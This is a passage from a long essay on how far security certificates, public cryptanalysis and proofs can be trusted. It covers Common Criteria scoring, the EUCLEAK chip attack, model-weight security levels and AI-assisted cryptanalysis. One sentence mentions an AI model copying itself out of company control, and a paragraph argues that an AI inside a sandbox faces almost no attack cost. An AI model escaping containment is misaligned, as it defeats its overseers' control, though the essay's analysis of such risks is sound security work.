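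An evaluator certifying the file server at AVA_VAN.2 could therefore notice the swap, score it at 20 and leave it out of the report. When the AI tool cuts the score to 5, the owner still has a valid certificate and gets no warning. If the evaluators listed every weakness they considered, with its score, someone else could rescore them when the effort needed for an attack changes.

The scheme is also poorly suited to chains of small flaws. O'Donoghue describes an attack that took over the protected part of a phone's processor through four vulnerabilities, each of which scored only 6 to 8 points for the work of finding it. He lists attacks with several parts among the things the smartcard method hardly covers. Under the general manual, several weaknesses together can justify a lower rating than any of them alone, but evaluators must use their own judgment to make the adjustment.

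The vulnerability analysis excludes some attacks. The manual instructs evaluators to consider weaknesses in how the product uses a cryptographic algorithm, but not weaknesses in the algorithm itself. Even an AVA_VAN.5 certificate therefore rests on the assumption that the underlying cipher is strong.

An attack that nobody has thought of is the hardest omission to correct, because evaluators can't score it. In its guidance, ENISA lists attacks that evaluators must at least consider, says that the list is not exhaustive and encourages them to search for new ones. How well that search works depends on the evaluators.

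### Fourteen years inside certified chips

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) broke the Infineon security chip at the core of the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are when logging in. Chips with the same cryptographic software had been through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at AVA_VAN.4 for the chips that protect computers' keys and at AVA_VAN.5 for the rest.

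The flaw was in how the chip produced digital signatures. To sign a message, it combines a secret key d with a fresh random number k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod N.

Here h is a number computed from the message, N is a fixed public number, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k (mod N). Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get d and then sign as the owner of the device.

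Infineon's software calculated the inverse through a series of divisions, whose timing depended on the number being inverted. A probe held near the chip can pick up that timing from its electromagnetic emissions. As a protection, the software multiplied k by a random "mask" before inverting the result. But the mask was only 32 bits long, compared with 256 bits for k, so an attacker who recovered the masked number could try all of the roughly four billion possible masks.

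The evaluators had missed a secret calculation whose running time varied, and a mask too short to hide the result. Roche noticed the variation simply by comparing recordings of several signatures, and found it surprising in such a sensitive operation. Turning it into an attack was much harder. Roche knew of no published attack of this kind on that method of inversion, and other researchers had described the method as safe for that reason. The evaluators probably overlooked a weakness that much of their field had overlooked too.

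Bad luck is unlikely to explain why all 80 evaluations missed the flaw. If each had an independent 10% chance of finding it, all 80 would miss it only about once in 4,600 times. Either the chance was far lower than 10%, or the evaluations were so similar that the later ones added little. Eighty certificates for the same software are much weaker evidence of its security than 80 separate attempts to break it would be.

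The evaluators' laboratories can read the source code, so they did not lack information. Roche could not read it and worked out the design from the chip's emissions, using a cheap smartcard with a similar Infineon chip that let the user choose the keys.

Roche did have more time. The project began in early 2022, stopped for about a year, produced a negative result in 2023 and was then "definitely closed". Roche reopened it in early 2024 and had a working attack by March. An evaluator limited to the three person-months that ENISA allows for a new chip would probably have reported nothing.

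The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche used an oscilloscope worth another €30,000 for the YubiKey, but is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. An attacker has to open the device and record it for a few minutes, then spend up to a day on calculations. If the account also requires a password, the attacker needs that too.

Scoring this attack with ENISA's smartcard table shows roughly how far short the chip fell. The table adds separate points for inventing an attack and for repeating it, and AVA_VAN.5 requires a total of at least 31.

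| Factor | Inventing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | over four months: 6 | under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | expert: 5 | expert: 4 |
| Equipment | specialized: 3 | specialized: 4 |
| Finding a suitable practice card | 2 | – |
| Total | 16 | 11 |

The total is 27, four points short of passing. Small changes in judgment would raise or lower it. The equipment costs about €10,000, nearly cheap enough to count as standard, and if it were rated that way the total would drop to 23. If both stages needed experts in two separate fields, the total would rise to 31 and the chip would pass. Under ENISA's rules, the developer can challenge a rating before certification, and if the parties can't agree, the certification body decides.

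### What recertification did

Roche told Infineon about the attack in April 2024, and by late July Infineon had a working fix that makes the mask as long as k. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which had certified many of the chips, then issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with updated software. The office was still analyzing other products that use Infineon's chips and software.

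Infineon had offered Roche a repaired chip to examine. Roche declined because the repair would be hard to confirm without the source code, and left the check to the evaluation laboratories. The new certificates therefore come from the same process that missed the flaw. They are good evidence that the repair stops this attack, since the laboratories now know what to look for, but they provide little evidence about whether a similar flaw remains elsewhere in the software.

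Many of the old devices will never get the fix. Owners can't update the software on a YubiKey, so every YubiKey 5 with software older than version 5.7 will stay vulnerable. Yubico, the manufacturer, had already been replacing Infineon's cryptographic software with its own.

### Certificates that have held

Most certified chips have no published break. Roche names only a few other important breaks from recent years, including an earlier attack by Roche and colleagues on the chip in Google's Titan security key, which took about ten hours of access to the device. Even in Infineon's software, Roche's first attack, on a more obvious step of the signature calculation, failed. The German government found that its identity card, which contains Infineon chips, was not vulnerable to EUCLEAK.

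This record is better than ordinary software's, in which AI models found thousands of new flaws in 2026. But few people have the equipment and patience to attack such chips, and here too failed attacks and some successful ones go unreported, so a chip with no known break in ten years may have resisted many skilled attackers or almost none.

The certificates have been most useful against attackers well below the stated limit. Even after EUCLEAK, a thief who finds a YubiKey but has no laboratory can't copy it. Roche advises people to keep using the affected devices because they still protect against fake login pages, which are a far more common danger than copying.

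### Safes, product labels and model weights

Safe makers have long stated the limits of their products. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates a safe TL-15 if its door withstands skilled testers with a specified set of tools for 15 minutes, counting only the time they spend working on the safe. TL-30 means 30 minutes with a wider set of tools, and other ratings add cutting torches or explosives. Owners understand that a TL-15 safe can be opened, and they can use the rating to estimate how soon a guard must arrive.

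A safe's rating is easier to interpret than a chip's, because drilling through steel takes a burglar roughly as long as it takes a tester with the same drill, while a software attack that took months to invent may take only seconds to repeat.

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 describes attackers in words. Products certified as "basic" should withstand known basic risks. "Substantial" covers attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. In the EU's version of the Common Criteria, the "high" label starts at AVA_VAN.3, which requires only that every working attack score at least 14 points. Under the general table, an attack that takes an expert three months with public information and an ordinary computer scores 16, so it would not prevent a product from being certified as "high". A buyer has to look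 up the AVA_VAN level to learn what the label covers.

For AI models, the closest equivalent is a set of security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024). Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
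|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | one person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | professionals making opportunistic attacks | one person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | the top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

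These levels are a planning guide, so aiming for SL3 does not mean a developer has passed a test. They also rate attackers by headcount and budget, but AI changes how much a given number of people can do. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, close to the attacker budget for SL3. Ten criminals with the same tools would be much stronger than the ten RAND considered in 2024.

Some AI companies publish similar limits. The security standard Anthropic applied to its most capable models in 2025 covered attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded state programs that specifically target the company, the few other groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale to recommend security in line with SL2 for some dangerous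 abilities and SL4 for a model that could automate AI research.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, each company specifies which attackers its security should stop. The list must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state, but the company judges which others to expect. Insider threats include an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company's control.

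The public can learn from such statements which attackers a company doesn't claim to stop, and can hold it to stopping the others. But the statements are goals, and outsiders usually can't see the test results behind them. A Common Criteria certificate covers a narrower claim, but a laboratory has at least tried to refute it.

### What still costs an AI something

Time and expertise account for at most 27 of the 57 points in the general Common Criteria table, but they often make up most of a software attack's score. In the file-server example, they supplied 16 of the 20 points. A rating built mainly on those two factors gives little assurance against an attacker with plenty of skill and time.

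The other factors are harder for AI to reduce. Suppose an attack on a chip destroys so many samples that it takes at least 100 of them (10 points), and also needs custom-made equipment (7) and closely guarded design information (7). It scores 24 even if skill and time add no points. AI could still lower that score, for instance by working out the design from the finished product, as Roche did by hand. But a program can't easily obtain 100 chips or an electron microscope. An owner who expects AI attackers could therefore recalculate every score with time and expertise set to zero, and see which attacks still score high.

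That recalculation provides little assurance when the attacker is an AI running inside the defense. An AI in a sandbox has constant access to it, so access adds no points. If the AI helped write the sandbox's code, knowledge adds none either, and the computer it runs on may be all the equipment it needs. Every attack the evaluators thought of could then score close to zero, so the sandbox would have to contain no exploitable flaw.

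## What years of public attacks show about ciphers and hash functions

Common Criteria evaluators take the strength of a product's cipher for granted, and so does an owner who encrypts the payroll on the file server. Nobody has proved that the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher most of them rely on, is hard to break. People trust it because its designers published every detail in 1998, specialists have attacked it ever since, and the best attacks are still far too slow to be practical.

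This public effort resembles a penetration test that lasts for decades and is open to anyone. Cryptanalysts, who study how to break ciphers, build their reputations by breaking something famous. They also publish attacks that only partly work, so outsiders can see how close the attackers have come to a full break.

### Bits of security

AES-128 has a 128-bit key, so there are 2^128 possible keys for an attacker to try. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) defines *x* bits of security as the computation needed to break AES with an *x*-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the work. Cook estimates that trying every 128-bit key would take enough energy to boil all the water on Earth, while an 85-bit search would take enough to boil a lake and cost perhaps $100 million.

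Many schemes, including hash functions, have fewer bits of security than their size suggests. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. An attacker who finds a collision, two files with the same fingerprint, can get someone to approve one file and then substitute the other. Among *k* files there are about *k*²/2 pairs, so with *M* possible fingerprints a collision becomes likely once *k* is near the square root of *M*. A 128-bit hash function therefore gives at most 64 bits of security against collisions.

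Cryptographers call a scheme broken when an attack needs less work than the designers promised, even if nobody could afford the attack.

### The margin in AES

AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten similar steps called rounds. Cryptanalysts first attack versions with fewer rounds, then try to add more. By 2000, the year the US government chose AES, they had an attack on seven rounds that was faster than trying every key. They later made it much faster, but in 2026 comparable attacks still reached only seven rounds.

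One known attack covers all ten rounds of AES-128. Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published it in 2011. It takes about 2^126 steps, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key, so it technically breaks the cipher but is far too slow to use in practice.

The margin also depends on the threat model. In 2009, Alex Biryukov and Khovratovich described an attack on all 14 rounds of AES-256, the version with the longest key, that takes about 2^99.5 steps. The attack works only if the victim encrypts data under several keys that differ in ways the attacker chose, which well-designed software never does.

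This record is more informative than a clean penetration test because it shows how far the failed attacks got. If attackers had gained a round every few years, users would have had time to replace the cipher. The three unbroken rounds provide less assurance against an attacker with an entirely new method, who might not need to break them one at a time.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on reduced-round AES that Anthropic researchers found using the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the model removed a guessing step from an existing seven-round attack and made it 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of eight to ten bits. The attack still needs an impractical amount of data.

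Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, thinks the model's failure to find a stronger attack, let alone one on the full cipher, may matter more than the attack it found. That failure is useful evidence because the model had just improved on published work. But The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* puts the cost of the research at about $100,000, so the search was small by the standards of a government or a leading AI company.

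### Sixty-nine candidates

AES alone can't show how often a cipher that looks sound turns out to be weak. A competition gives a better estimate because its entries are listed before anyone knows which will fail. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posted 69 candidates for post-quantum cryptography, schemes meant to resist even quantum computers. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break the RSA and elliptic-curve systems that protect most internet connections.

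Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counts a candidate as broken if its smallest proposed version is known to be easier to break than AES-128. By that definition, 20 of the 69 candidates were broken during the first round, which ended in January 2019. Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, report that eight candidates had been attacked by the end of 2017, some within days. Later stages had fewer candidates and fewer breaks.

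| Group of candidates | Number | Known failures |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round entries | 69 | 20 during that round |
| Chosen for the third round, July 2020 | 15 | at least 3 (GeMSS, Rainbow, SIKE) |
| Chosen as winners or for more study, July 2022 | 8 | 1 (SIKE) |

One of the eight schemes in the last group failed, but with so few schemes the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 53%. Bernstein also points out that any process that excludes schemes already known to be broken has a perfect record on the day of selection, and its mistakes come to light only later.

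Bernstein also compared the known failure rates of all 69 entries, the 49 that survived the first round, and those NIST picked for the second. The rates were high in all three groups and did not differ as one might expect. The earlier competition that produced AES started similarly, with about a third of its 15 entries broken within 12 months.

Bernstein has a stake in the argument because he helped design NTRU Prime, which competed with the eventual winner, Kyber. The NTRU Prime team's *Risks of lattice KEMs* (2021) had warned of "cryptanalytic overload" in the competition. Even so, his count is conservative because it treats doubtful cases as safe. For example, Kyber's designers estimated in their documentation that breaking the smallest version would take 2^151 basic operations, give or take a factor of 2^16. The low end of that range is well below NIST's minimum of 2^143, but Bernstein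 does not count this version as broken.

### An hour on one core

SIKE let two parties agree on a secret key over an open connection, using a method that dated from 2011. In July 2022, NIST chose it for a fourth round of study. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest proposed version in about an hour on one processor core.

The secret in SIKE is a route between two elliptic curves. Finding a route from its endpoints alone still seems hard, but SIKE also required publishing what the route did to certain points, because the other party needed that information. Castryck and Decru combined this information with a theorem Ernst Kani proved in 1997 to check a guess at one small part of the route before going on to the next. This let them recover the route through a series of easy searches, avoiding a single infeasible one.

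Experts had seen a hint of this in 2017, when Christophe Petit used the same extra points to attack unusual variants of the method, though not SIKE itself. Kani's theorem had been public for 25 years, but the field lacked someone who knew both subjects well enough to connect them.

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of seven finalists in the third round. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover a key for its smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop. This break came with more warning, since an earlier attack by Beullens had already reduced Rainbow's estimated strength.

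Larger keys can offset an attack that removes 20 bits of security, but they could not have protected SIKE. The work required by improved versions of the attack on SIKE grows so slowly with key size that any key large enough to resist them would be too large to use. The distance between the best known attack and the promised strength is therefore good evidence about gradual progress in attacks, but weak evidence about a collapse like SIKE's.

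### What the public didn't know

Public cryptanalysis leaves out the attacks that spy agencies keep to themselves.

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), AES's predecessor, in the early 1970s with help from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and watches how the difference spreads. Some output differences turn up more often than they would by chance, which reveals parts of the key.

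The new method worked badly against DES, which seemed strange because DES was older than the method. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, explained that the IBM team had known of the technique by 1974 and had built DES to resist it, and that the NSA had asked them to keep it secret. For about 16 years, a cipher could withstand every published attack and still be weak against one that the NSA knew. This was true of versions of FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987.

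The weakness that made DES obsolete, its 56-bit key, was public from the start. Critics in the 1970s complained that the key was too short, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in less than three days.

The hash function MD5 is another case of secret knowledge, though researchers had publicly broken MD5 before the secret attack was discovered. Ronald Rivest published the function in 1992. Hans Dobbertin found a flaw in its core in 1996, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced full collisions in 2004, and in 2008 another team used collisions to forge a certificate that web browsers would trust. When researchers discovered the Flame spyware in 2012, Marc Stevens examined its forged Microsoft certificate and found traces of an unpublished collision attack.

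Flame's makers had a better method of attacking MD5 than the public did, but the public had known for eight years that MD5 was unsafe against collisions. Microsoft was still accepting it in part of its licensing system. A system owner who had abandoned MD5 when public researchers first produced collisions would also have been safe from the secret attack. The public had no such warning about DES, because no public result before 1990 gave any sign that differential cryptanalysis existed.

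### How long an unbroken scheme will last

Suppose a scheme has survived for *T* years and we know nothing about how long such schemes usually last. The astronomer J. Richard Gott proposed treating the present as a random moment in the scheme's lifetime. The present is then equally likely to fall in the first half or the second, so the scheme has an even chance of lasting at least another *T* years.

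More generally, the scheme survives another *t* years if the *T* years so far are less than *T*/(*T* + *t*) of its total life. The chance of that is also *T*/(*T* + *t*). Littlewood and Strigini derived the same formula for a program that has run without failing. It gives the following estimates.

| Scheme | Published | Age | Chance of lasting ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIKE's method, early 2022 | 2011 | 11 years | 52% |
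| Rainbow, early 2022 | 2005 | 17 years | 63% |
| AES, 2026 | 1998 | 28 years | 74% |
| Elliptic-curve cryptography, 2026 | 1985 | 41 years | 80% |

The first two schemes were broken within the year, but that is weak evidence about the formula, because the table includes them only because they were broken. NIST's candidates are a fairer test. Counting from the submission deadline, the entries were one month old at the end of 2017. The formula gives a one-month-old scheme about a 7% chance of lasting 13 more months, but 49 of the 69 entries, or 71%, survived the round.

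The estimate was much too low partly because most of the entries used older ideas. This is a general weakness of the method, because the result depends on the chosen start date. Kyber was nine years old in 2026, but the type of mathematical problem it relies on dates from 2005. Counting from 2005 raises the estimated chance of ten more years from 47% to 68%.

Bernstein mentions another model, in which every scheme is breakable and the chance that it remains unbroken shrinks exponentially with the time people spend searching for an attack, like the exp(−*rt*) in the file-server example. Bernstein objects that each scheme has its own *r*, so the model can explain any result. A break counts as confirmation, and if a scheme is still unbroken, the explanation is that people haven't searched long enough.

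### When attackers suddenly work harder

Years are a poor measure of how much effort has gone into attacking a scheme if the effort per year changes. Suppose cryptanalysts have put one unit of effort a year into a scheme for 40 years. If we count effort instead of years, the chance that the scheme survives *e* more units is 40/(40 + *e*). The table shows what happens if AI raises the yearly effort.

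| Effort per year from now on | Chance of surviving one year | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, as before | 98% | 80% |
| 10 units | 80% | 29% |
| 100 units | 29% | 4% |

At 100 units a year, the even-odds point comes after less than five months instead of 40 years, even though the scheme and its clean 40-year record are unchanged.

The estimate assumes that a practical attack exists. If the owner instead gives a 50% chance that none exists, and applies the formula only to the other half, the scheme's chance of surviving a year at 100 units rises from 29% to 64%. Surviving that year would then raise the chance that no practical attack exists from 50% to 78%. A large increase in attack effort therefore makes a clean record from before the increase less reassuring, but a clean record under the new effort is much more reassuring.

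Both calculations treat a unit of AI effort as equal to a unit of human effort. AI effort may be less productive if the models mostly repeat known ideas, or more productive if they combine subjects that few people know both of, as Castryck and Decru did. Results from 2026 give some indication of which is the case.

### A hard problem that was slightly easier

In October 2026 an AI overturned two beliefs about how fast certain problems can be solved. The beliefs rested on the same sort of evidence as trust in ciphers. The first problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The second, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. After decades of failing to do much better, theorists had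 adopted the hypothesis that nobody could lower either exponent.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude discovered. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a trillion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent cuts the work by only about 2%, even if each step takes no longer than before. Halving the work would require a list of around 10^376 numbers.

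The two researchers had tried similar approaches without success. Claude's algorithm adapts a method that Coppersmith, the DES designer, published in 1982, and uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. As with SIKE, both ideas had been public for decades. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many people had come to regard a related problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field, "and the evidence seemed good."

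The evidence was also less varied than it looked. Theorists had linked many hard problems by showing that a faster method for one would give a faster method for another. They took the lack of progress on each problem as evidence that the others were hard too. When Claude found a faster method for one of the central problems, it led to faster methods for the others. The 80 evaluations of Infineon's chip software were also less varied than they looked.

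No widely used cipher depends on 3SUM or APSP. The result gives reason to doubt that a problem is exactly as hard as experts think just because they have failed to find a faster method, but much less reason to expect ciphers to lose most of their security. If an attack lowered the exponent for a 128-bit cipher in the same proportion as for 3SUM, the cipher would still have 127.95 bits of security.

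### AI attacks on candidate ciphers

Other AI results reduced security more. HAWK, a signature scheme, is a candidate in a second NIST competition that began in 2022. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* notes that it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview found a previously unknown symmetry in HAWK's structure. The Next Web reports that this took about 60 hours of work.

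SC Media reports that the attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge, in three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Aumasson puts the security of the larger HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits, below its target of 128. That makes it about a million times easier to break than its designers intended, but breaking it is still impractical.

Models have also found mistakes in how designers use a hard problem. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents generate and test attacks, then reviewed the results. Eight published constructions did not do what their designers claimed. One was a commitment scheme, which should fix a message in advance like a sealed envelope, but it could be opened to show any message. None of the attacks solved the underlying mathematical problem, and neither did the attack on SIKE.

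*Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a benchmark on which models found a new way to recover keys from the cipher SpoC and an error in the published security proof of KINDI, one of the 69 candidates from 2017. Few people may have examined some of these designs closely, so an attack on an obscure scheme is weaker evidence of superhuman skill than the attack on HAWK, and much weaker than an attack on a widely used scheme.

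### Elliptic curves after 41 years

Such an attack apparently appeared in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on, while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. Because the flaws are mathematical, they had always been there. Three US agencies, including the NSA, confirmed that the discoveries affect some cryptography in use but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

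Neither the companies nor the government said which systems are affected. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but did not tell them to look for RSA. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) cautions that the curves the NSA did not exempt are not necessarily insecure, because the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.

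Cook reports a more specific rumor, of an attack that breaks an *N*-bit curve in about 2^(*N*/3) steps. Until now, the best attack took about 2^(*N*/2), because of the same square-root effect that limits hash functions. A 256-bit curve would then have 85 bits of security instead of 128, making it almost nine trillion times easier to break. Cook estimates that each attack would cost $100 million, so governments could afford to read selected messages but ordinary criminals could not.

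If the rumor is right, longer keys would have been worth using. The attack would reduce the security of the curves without eliminating it, and a 384-bit curve would still have 128 bits of security. An owner who had chosen one years ago would have been protected from an attack that no public researcher had imagined.

In 2015 the NSA dropped the 256-bit curve from its recommendations for secret government data. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency already knew of the weakness. The history of DES shows that this is possible, but a preference for longer keys would also explain the decision, and no known document settles the question.

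By the survival formula, elliptic-curve cryptography had a 98% chance of getting through 2026. One failure can't refute the formula, but the rise in attack effort is a better explanation than bad luck, and it applies to other old schemes as well. The rise also extends beyond two companies, as the Chinese lab MiniMax published its own report on cryptanalysis with an internal model in November.

The same attackers have also examined the intended replacements. The winning post-quantum schemes, ML-KEM (formerly Kyber) and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Shortly before the NSA's warning, Anthropic released four papers on lattices. *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (News Wire, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found a new way for a future quantum computer to attack these schemes, and that cryptographers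 considered it nowhere near a practical threat. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attack weakens the mathematics only slightly.

Valsorda finds this reassuring because it shows that the AI companies are attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this is the best they have found. The reasoning is sound, within limits. A tester that apparently weakened a 41-year-old system in months made little progress against the new ones, which is better evidence than several more years of people finding little would have been. But the conclusion depends on the companies disclosing their best attack, and they are keeping their methods for the other weaknesses secret. It also covers only the models of 2026.

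## Proofs meant to hold against any attacker

One new idea could end people's trust in AES, but a mathematical proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried or even imagined.

Suppose the payroll folder opens only with a random six-digit code, and the file server permanently locks the folder after three wrong guesses. An attacker who has to guess the code has at most a 3 in a million chance of getting in. That limit is the same for a curious employee and a superintelligence, because no calculation can make one code more likely than another.

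A proof like this covers every attacker within a model, which is a simplified description of the system and of what attackers can do to it. In the model of the payroll folder, the code is truly random, nobody has seen it, the server counts guesses correctly, and guessing is the only way in. The proof places no limit on an attacker who finds the code on a sticky note or uses the swap to get the file without a code, because both are outside the model.

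### Schemes that need no unproven assumption

Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a cipher called the one-time pad reveals nothing about a message except its length. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, and the sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. For any intercepted text, each possible message of that length corresponds to exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely. A ten-character text therefore fits "Hire Smith" as well as it fits "Fire Smith". An attacker with unlimited computing power who tried every key would only get a list of every possible ten-character message.

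A one-time pad requires the two sides to share a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send, and they must never reuse any of it. Soviet services in the 1940s used some pages of their pads twice. Combining two messages encrypted with the same key cancels the key out, which helped American codebreakers read parts of roughly 3,000 messages.

Shannon's proof covers secrecy but not tampering. An attacker who knows where a salary appears in an encrypted payroll can flip two bits and turn a 3 into a 9 without reading anything. Another unconditional scheme prevents this. The two sides share random numbers *a* and *b*, both below a large prime *p*. The sender treats the message as a number *m* below *p* and attaches the tag

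*t* = *a* × *m* + *b* mod *p*.

To substitute a different message, the attacker has to supply the correct tag for it. For every possible tag, exactly one pair (*a*, *b*) fits both that tag and the one the attacker saw, so all tags are equally likely and the attacker's chance is 1/*p*. If *p* is close to 2^128, that is about 1 in 10^38. The next message needs a new *b*.

Few systems work this way, because the two sides must first share a large amount of secret key by a safe route. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, can't be unconditionally secure, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try private keys until one matched the public key.

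### What a security reduction guarantees

Cryptographers usually have to settle for a security reduction, a proof that breaking a scheme would also solve a problem people believe is hard. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide such a proof into four parts: a description of the scheme, a definition of what the attacker can do and what counts as success, the assumptions, and an argument that a successful attack would show one of those assumptions to be false.

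A signature scheme called Full Domain Hash shows how the last step works. It uses a function *f* that anyone can compute but only the owner of a secret key can reverse. To sign a message, the owner hashes it to a number *h* and publishes the *s* for which *f*(*s*) = *h*. A mathematician who wants to reverse *f* on some number *y* could run a program that forges signatures and answer its requests for hashes. Most answers are numbers *f*(*s*) computed from a random *s*, so the mathematician can also supply a valid signature if the forger requests one. But the mathematician answers one request with *y*. If the forger then forges a signature for that message, the signature is the *s* for which *f*(*s*) = *y*. A good forger would therefore give a method for reversing *f*, so nobody can forge signatures if nobody can reverse *f*.

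The mathematician has to guess which message the forger will choose. If the forger asks for 2^60 hashes, the guess is right about once in 2^60 runs, so reversing *f* this way takes 2^60 times as long as forging. If reversing *f* is 128-bit hard, the proof guarantees only 68 bits of security, because a forger that needed 2^68 steps could be used to reverse *f* in 2^60 × 2^68 = 2^128 steps, which is no faster than people already thought possible. On Cook's scale, where an 85-bit search costs $100 million, a 68-bit search costs about $760.

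Cryptographers call this lost factor the tightness gap. Its size depends partly on the skill of whoever wrote the proof. Koblitz and Menezes report that Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a reduction for the most common version of the scheme in which the loss depends on how many signatures the attacker has seen. If the attacker has seen 2^30 signatures, the guarantee rises from 68 bits to 98, although the scheme is the same.

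A large gap therefore only sometimes means that an attack exists. For some schemes, the natural proof loses a factor equal to the number of users, and researchers have found attacks that run that many times faster when the attacker is willing to break into any user's account. A designer can compensate by using a harder problem, since a 188-bit problem with a loss of 2^60 still leaves 128 bits. But Koblitz and Menezes complain that standards bodies generally ignore the gap. They calculated that one proof guaranteed nothing for a random-number generator at a size others had called secure, because it ruled out only attackers whose running time was below a huge negative number.

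A reduction also guarantees no more security than its assumption provides. If the rumored attack on 256-bit elliptic curves is real, the proofs that rely on those curves are still correct, but they guarantee 43 fewer bits of security.

### A wrong proof, and the argument over "provable security"

Proofs can also contain mistakes. OCB2, a method for encrypting and authenticating data in one pass, was published with a security proof in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who sees the encryption of one well-chosen message can forge another. Others soon extended the attack to read messages as well. The attack needs almost no computing power and works however strong the underlying cipher is. The proof had seemed to rule it out, but relied on a general theorem that applies only under a certain condition, which decrypting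 a forged message could violate.

Koblitz and Menezes list ten other important proofs with errors, seven of them from the field's two leading conferences. Judging by publication dates, the errors went unreported for 2 to 11 years, typically seven or eight. Koblitz and Menezes blame a culture in which authors rush to meet conference deadlines and put their proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read.

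Their criticism began earlier, with *Another look at "provable security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2007), which argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to misleading papers. Koblitz then made the case to mathematicians in a magazine article, and several computer scientists replied. *My take on the Koblitz affair* (Aaronson, 2007) names Jonathan Katz and Oded Goldreich among them and recommends a more measured paper by Ivan Damgård, who thought that theorists and practitioners both often misunderstood what a proof means in practice.

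Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject these proofs for falling short of pure mathematics. He and Goldreich credit rigorous proof with turning cryptography from an art into a science. Koblitz and Menezes now agree with Katz about the snobbery. They accept that a proof forces designers to be precise and rules out whole categories of attack, and that a step nobody can prove may point to a real weakness. They still object to the word "proof", because outsiders take it to mean certainty and may stop examining the scheme.

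Like a list of broken defenses, their list of errors doesn't show how many proofs are correct. Some of the flawed proofs had simple repairs, and the schemes survived. One of the ten also concerns HMQV, a rival to a scheme that Menezes co-designed. But real attacks broke OCB2 and several schemes on their longer lists, so a published proof that few people have checked deserves limited trust.

### Programs that a machine has checked

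In formal verification, people or programs write a proof that some software meets a written specification. A program called a proof checker then confirms every step, which removes most human error.

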